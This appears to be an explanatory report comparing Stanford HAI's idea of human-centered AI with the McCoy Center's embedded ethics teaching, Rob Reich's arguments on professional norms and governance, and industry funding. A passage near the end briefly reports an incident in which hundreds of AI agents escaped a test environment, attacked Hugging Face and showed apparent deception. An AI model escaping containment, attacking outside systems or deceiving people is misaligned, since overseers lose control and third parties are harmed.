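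A 2024 Toronto study looked at whether students who had taken modules were better at recognizing ethical issues in work placements. According to its abstract in the University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations*, there were signs of a positive effect, and more assessment is needed.

The Harvard evidence is mixed. More than 80 percent of students in every pilot course found the sessions interesting. But in 2023 Lattman reported in Harvard's student newspaper (*What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?*) that few students took the program seriously and many thought it "funny-bad." Both could be true, since students may enjoy a session without taking it seriously, and the program had grown a great deal by then. Stanford is likely to have the same problem wherever assignments ask for only a few sentences on ethics at the end of a long problem set.

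### Conferences

The clearest joint event is the Embedded Ethics Conference of March 7, 2023, a one-day meeting for people who run embedded ethics programs or want to start one. The McCoy Center, HAI and the Computer Science Department hosted it, according to Stanford HAI's *Teaching Responsible Computer Science* (2023). Stanford HAI's *Embedded Ethics Conference* (2023) lists Creel, Newman, Reich and Sahami as the organizers, so the people behind Stanford's own program also ran the conference.

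Grosz said that Harvard's program had by then reached 9,500 students through 47 courses. Speakers advised newcomers to start with a few willing professors and to put ethics into core courses instead of adding a separate one, which students might treat as a formality. The experience of one speaker, Nicki Washington of Duke University, suggests that separate courses can work too. She had started an elective on race, gender, class and computing with 20 students in 2020, and enrollment had since grown to 100 because of demand.

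People from both organizations spoke at the Conference on Ethics and Agentic AI, held at Stanford on June 1, 2026, but it was not a joint event. Its sponsors were the McCoy Center and AI2050, a program of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, according to Stanford University's *Conference on Ethics and Agentic AI* (2026). The conference covered AI agents, systems that act with some independence, and in what sense they really are agents. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at HAI, was on a panel. Reich spoke with James Manyika of Google in a "fireside chat," and the program listed Reich by his McCoy Center title but not his HAI title.

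## What place does ethics have in HAI's idea of human-centered AI?

HAI uses "human-centered AI" to mean AI that is designed for, and judged by, its effects on people, communities and society. The idea is partly ethical because it involves a view of what makes a technology good. In practice, HAI treats it mainly as a way to choose research and design systems, and its recent statements of purpose rarely use the word "ethics."

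### What HAI has meant by "human-centered"

When HAI launched in 2019, Stanford's then-president, Marc Tessier-Lavigne, spoke of "putting humanists and social scientists alongside people who are developing artificial intelligence," according to Research Live's *Stanford University launches AI institute*. Etchemendy, who led the institute with Li, is a philosopher. The founding principle, as Stanford HAI restated it in 2026, was that Stanford could lead in developing AI and also lead discussions of what it means to be fully human when machines are intelligent.

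The merger with Stanford Data Science brought a new mission and new pillars. The older pillars in the table come from Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Scholars Find Support for Innovation in a Time of Uncertainty* (2025). At that time, applicants for HAI's largest grants had to show how their work fit these older pillars.

| | Before the merger | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Improve the human condition through AI research, education, policy and practice | Advance humanity through AI and data science |
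| First pillar | Understanding AI's effects on people and society | Discovery across fields |
| Second pillar | Augmenting human abilities | Education, from school to lifelong learning |
| Third pillar | AI inspired by human intelligence | Understanding and shaping AI's effects on society |

Two of the old pillars were about what sort of AI to build. None of the new ones is, and almost any large university could adopt them for its own AI institute. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the old pillars covered only research and the new ones cover all of HAI's work.

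The new HAI's claim to be "human-centered" therefore rests mostly on Landay's account of how to do the work. He writes on Stanford HAI's home page that AI can have side effects on people who never use it, so designers have to think about the user, the community and society at the same time. For example, a navigation app that sends drivers through quiet streets may suit the drivers but annoy the residents. Landay wants researchers to weigh such effects from the start of a project until long after its release. In May 2026, seven years after the launch, he was still working out what this means in practice.

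In *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI's Next Era* (2026), a Stanford HAI interview about the merger, he said that HAI's perspective means building systems that "augment people rather than replace them." He also said that human-centered AI cannot reflect only Western values, and that researchers should shape it with diverse communities instead of imposing it on them. HAI has begun working with universities in Asia, the Middle East and Europe.

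### Where ethics comes in by name

Ethics was more visible a few months earlier in Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), where Etchemendy, Landay, Li and Manning listed it among the things universities can put ahead of short-term profit. They wanted research teams to combine ethics, social science and design with technical work, and named dignity, equity and the common good as human-centered values.

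Neither the merger announcement nor the interview contains the word "ethics." Landay explained the societal impact pillar with three examples: economic research on jobs, research on how companies reorganize work, and new design methods. Ethics presumably belongs under this pillar too, but much of the work there could go ahead without it; an economist, for example, can measure AI's effect on wages without asking whether that effect is fair.

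One shouldn't make too much of a missing word. The ESR requirement is a firmer commitment than a sentence in a mission statement.

### Designing well and deciding whether to build

The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society treats ethical reflection as a skill that students learn in class and then use on real problems in the technology industry. It wants the habit to become "second nature" for faculty, staff and industry leaders as well, and thinks Stanford has a special responsibility because so much of Silicon Valley grew out of it. Wenar's remark about not telling people what to think suggests that the Center does not prescribe answers. In the Embedded Ethics problem on rising seas, for example, students could argue for either building or waiting.

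Both organizations want researchers to think about social effects early, while they can still change the design, and both care about people other than the user. HAI, however, has already settled some questions that an ethics class would leave open, such as whether AI should augment people or replace them. Its answer, "Augment, don't replace," sounds right for teachers, but if a machine can do a job that regularly injures people, replacing them might be better, provided that someone looks after those who lose their income.

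Political philosophers also ask who should decide. In 2022, Bernstein's team used one of HAI's large grants to begin a project on building "societal values" into the algorithms that rank social media posts. The team tested its methods by re-ranking the Twitter feeds of more than 1,000 people in real time. Good design can make such a system work and keep it pleasant to use, but it can't settle whose values should count, or whether a company, a government or each user should choose them. The team's next step was to build tools that let users shape their own feeds. That is one possible answer, but some people will choose feeds that make public debate worse.

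Another ethical question is whether to build something at all. Reich's example is a model that predicts from a person's face whether they will commit a crime. He compares the idea to phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. If he is right, a conscientious designer could not make the model acceptable by collecting more representative photographs and testing for racial bias, even if those steps made it more accurate for every group.

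HAI does discuss such questions in public. In September 2026, Reich was one of three speakers on an HAI panel about whether anyone can slow AI down and who decides how much risk is acceptable. So the contrast is between two methods, and people at HAI use both.

### Reich's case for professional norms

Reich's face-reading example comes from a longer argument he made in a June 2022 interview with Stanford HAI. He called AI science "a late-stage teenager," aware of its powers but not yet able to control its risky behavior. Medicine and law have had a long time to develop professional norms, while computer science began in the 1950s and its graduates became powerful only in the 2000s.

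Reich's main comparison was with CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. After Jennifer Doudna, one of its inventors, had a nightmare about Hitler getting hold of it, she helped bring biomedical researchers together, and they agreed to a moratorium on editing human eggs, sperm and embryos. When a researcher edited embryos anyway, other scientists shunned him, journals refused his papers, and the Chinese government eventually imprisoned him. Reich said almost nobody can name an AI scientist whose colleagues shunned them over a model they built.

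He thought company codes of conduct did little good, because they don't stop bad practice at other companies. He wanted norms for the whole profession:

- Developers would study how a model might harm marginalized groups before releasing it.
- They would limit the collection of personal data from the internet without consent.
- They would restrict facial recognition in public places.

Prominent scientists would have to speak up for these norms, and outside auditors would have to check on companies. Reich also suggested "algorithmic impact statements," modeled on the environmental studies that builders must complete before a large project. He cited the ESR as an example of the proactive approach he had in mind.

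The CRISPR case only partly supports Reich's argument. The moratorium did not prevent the experiment, and a government, not a professional society, imposed the harshest punishment. Shunning also works best on people whose careers depend on journals and conferences, and many researchers at AI companies do not need either. Reich himself said that the AI field cannot simply adopt medicine's norms, and he also wanted outside regulation.

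His argument is also in some tension with HAI's commitment to openness. Landay wants open code, data and models, because nobody can tell whether a system is safe without knowing what is in it. Reich complained in 2022 that developers could share a model openly with people who would misuse it. Outsiders find flaws in open models that a company might miss or hide, but a developer who has released a dangerous model cannot take it back. One way to handle this is to decide case by case. Reich praised a proposal along those lines from members of HAI's center on foundation models, who wanted a review board to set norms for releasing such models.

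### From ethics to governance

Reich has since moved away from the word "ethics." In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, he told researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, that "AI governance is the phrase of choice, not AI ethics" (Reich, 2025). (AISIs are government AI safety institutes like the one he had just left.) He prefers "governance" because it covers both law and professional norms, and he thinks each depends on the other. A legislature can require digital watermarks on AI content, but nobody can enforce the law until engineers work out the technical standard. His example of immaturity this time was red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. He said every company invents its own version, so the results are hard to compare.

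His recent policy work is mostly about this kind of testing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers developers who train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and has extra rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law lets companies choose how they manage risk but requires them to disclose the evidence, and it lets government bodies check their claims. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes this as a way to collect evidence for later policy.

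From January 2027, the California Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the law's definitions, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). The definitions matter because a threshold based on computing power goes out of date as developers learn to build more capable models with less of it. Reich and Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a report for the department's workshops that recommends how to carry out the transparency rules. Stanford HAI dates the report September 25 without a year, but it must be from 2026, since Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on September 29, 2025.

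That same month Newsom chose Reich as one of four experts to advise on a new executive order, which calls for independent oversight of AI companies and an emergency shut-off for the most advanced models. Pinney (2026), in *Professor Rob Reich to serve on Newsom's AI advisory group*, asked him about an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reich said that a more secure test environment would be a "band-aid," and that better ways of measuring what AI can do would help more. At the HAI panel, he had said that what worried him most was the agents' apparent deception, according to Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*

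Another paper, *Beyond Pilots and PR*, by Vera Lummis, Angela Aristidou and Reich, draws on Reich's long interest in philanthropy. It examines partnerships between nonprofits and leading AI companies and recommends ways to structure them. HAI dates it October 7 without giving a year, but it is almost certainly from 2026, because HAI was featuring it on its home page that November.

### Can universities be the alternative?

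In 2021 Reich argued that society should not leave critical questions about AI to scientists who answer to corporate leaders, and that the frontier of AI research should be in universities. He was one of the respondents to the economist Daron Acemoglu in *Forum*, a Boston Review debate on redesigning AI.

HAI's leaders reached a similar conclusion in their 2025 essay, but they were mainly concerned that companies had stopped sharing their research, while Reich was concerned about who holds power over the technology. They pointed to Meta's cuts to its research lab and Google DeepMind's six-month delays on publishing papers. They also worried that universities lacked the computers, data and engineers to train students to work on large models.

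Cost makes either version of the argument hard to put into practice. Google spent less than $1,000 on computing for its first transformer model in 2017 and almost $200 million for Gemini Ultra in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024). HAI's large grants for 2026 came to $3.5 million for seven teams. Salaries are a problem too. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues tracked 42,000 AI researchers over two decades and found that the top 1 percent of industry scientists who publish now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001.

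HAI's leaders propose research centers that share computers, data and staff across several countries, and the Marlowe cluster already lets Stanford faculty train foundation models. Pooling resources could keep universities involved in important research, but it is unlikely to put them ahead of the companies.

### Industry donors and advisers

Universities are also less separate from industry than the argument implies. HAI gets money from individual donors, foundations, companies and government. Google supplies cloud computing credits worth up to $100,000 per project. When HAI launched, the investor Reid Hoffman chaired its advisory council, whose members included Eric Schmidt of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Jeff Dean of Google, and Marissa Mayer, the former head of Yahoo. Hoffman and Michelle Yee also fund HAI's largest grants. Li and Hennessy, both from Stanford, now chair the council,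 which Hennessy says will offer an outside perspective and help find resources.

None of this shows that a donor has steered HAI's research. But Reich's worry about scientists who answer to corporate leaders applies, in a weaker form, to professors who need corporate money. Even though they can say what they like about a company, they might avoid projects its executives would dislike.

HAI openly defends these partnerships. Vanessa Parli, its director of research, said in 2025 that cooperation between universities, government and industry had "always been essential to driving innovation that benefits society." With federal research funding falling, she argued, HAI's grants mattered more than ever. This is a good reason to take the money, but it doesn't explain how HAI keeps funders from influencing its choice of research. Landay's policy of openness helps to some extent, since anyone can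 check published work for bias toward a sponsor, but it is much less useful for spotting projects that nobody proposed.
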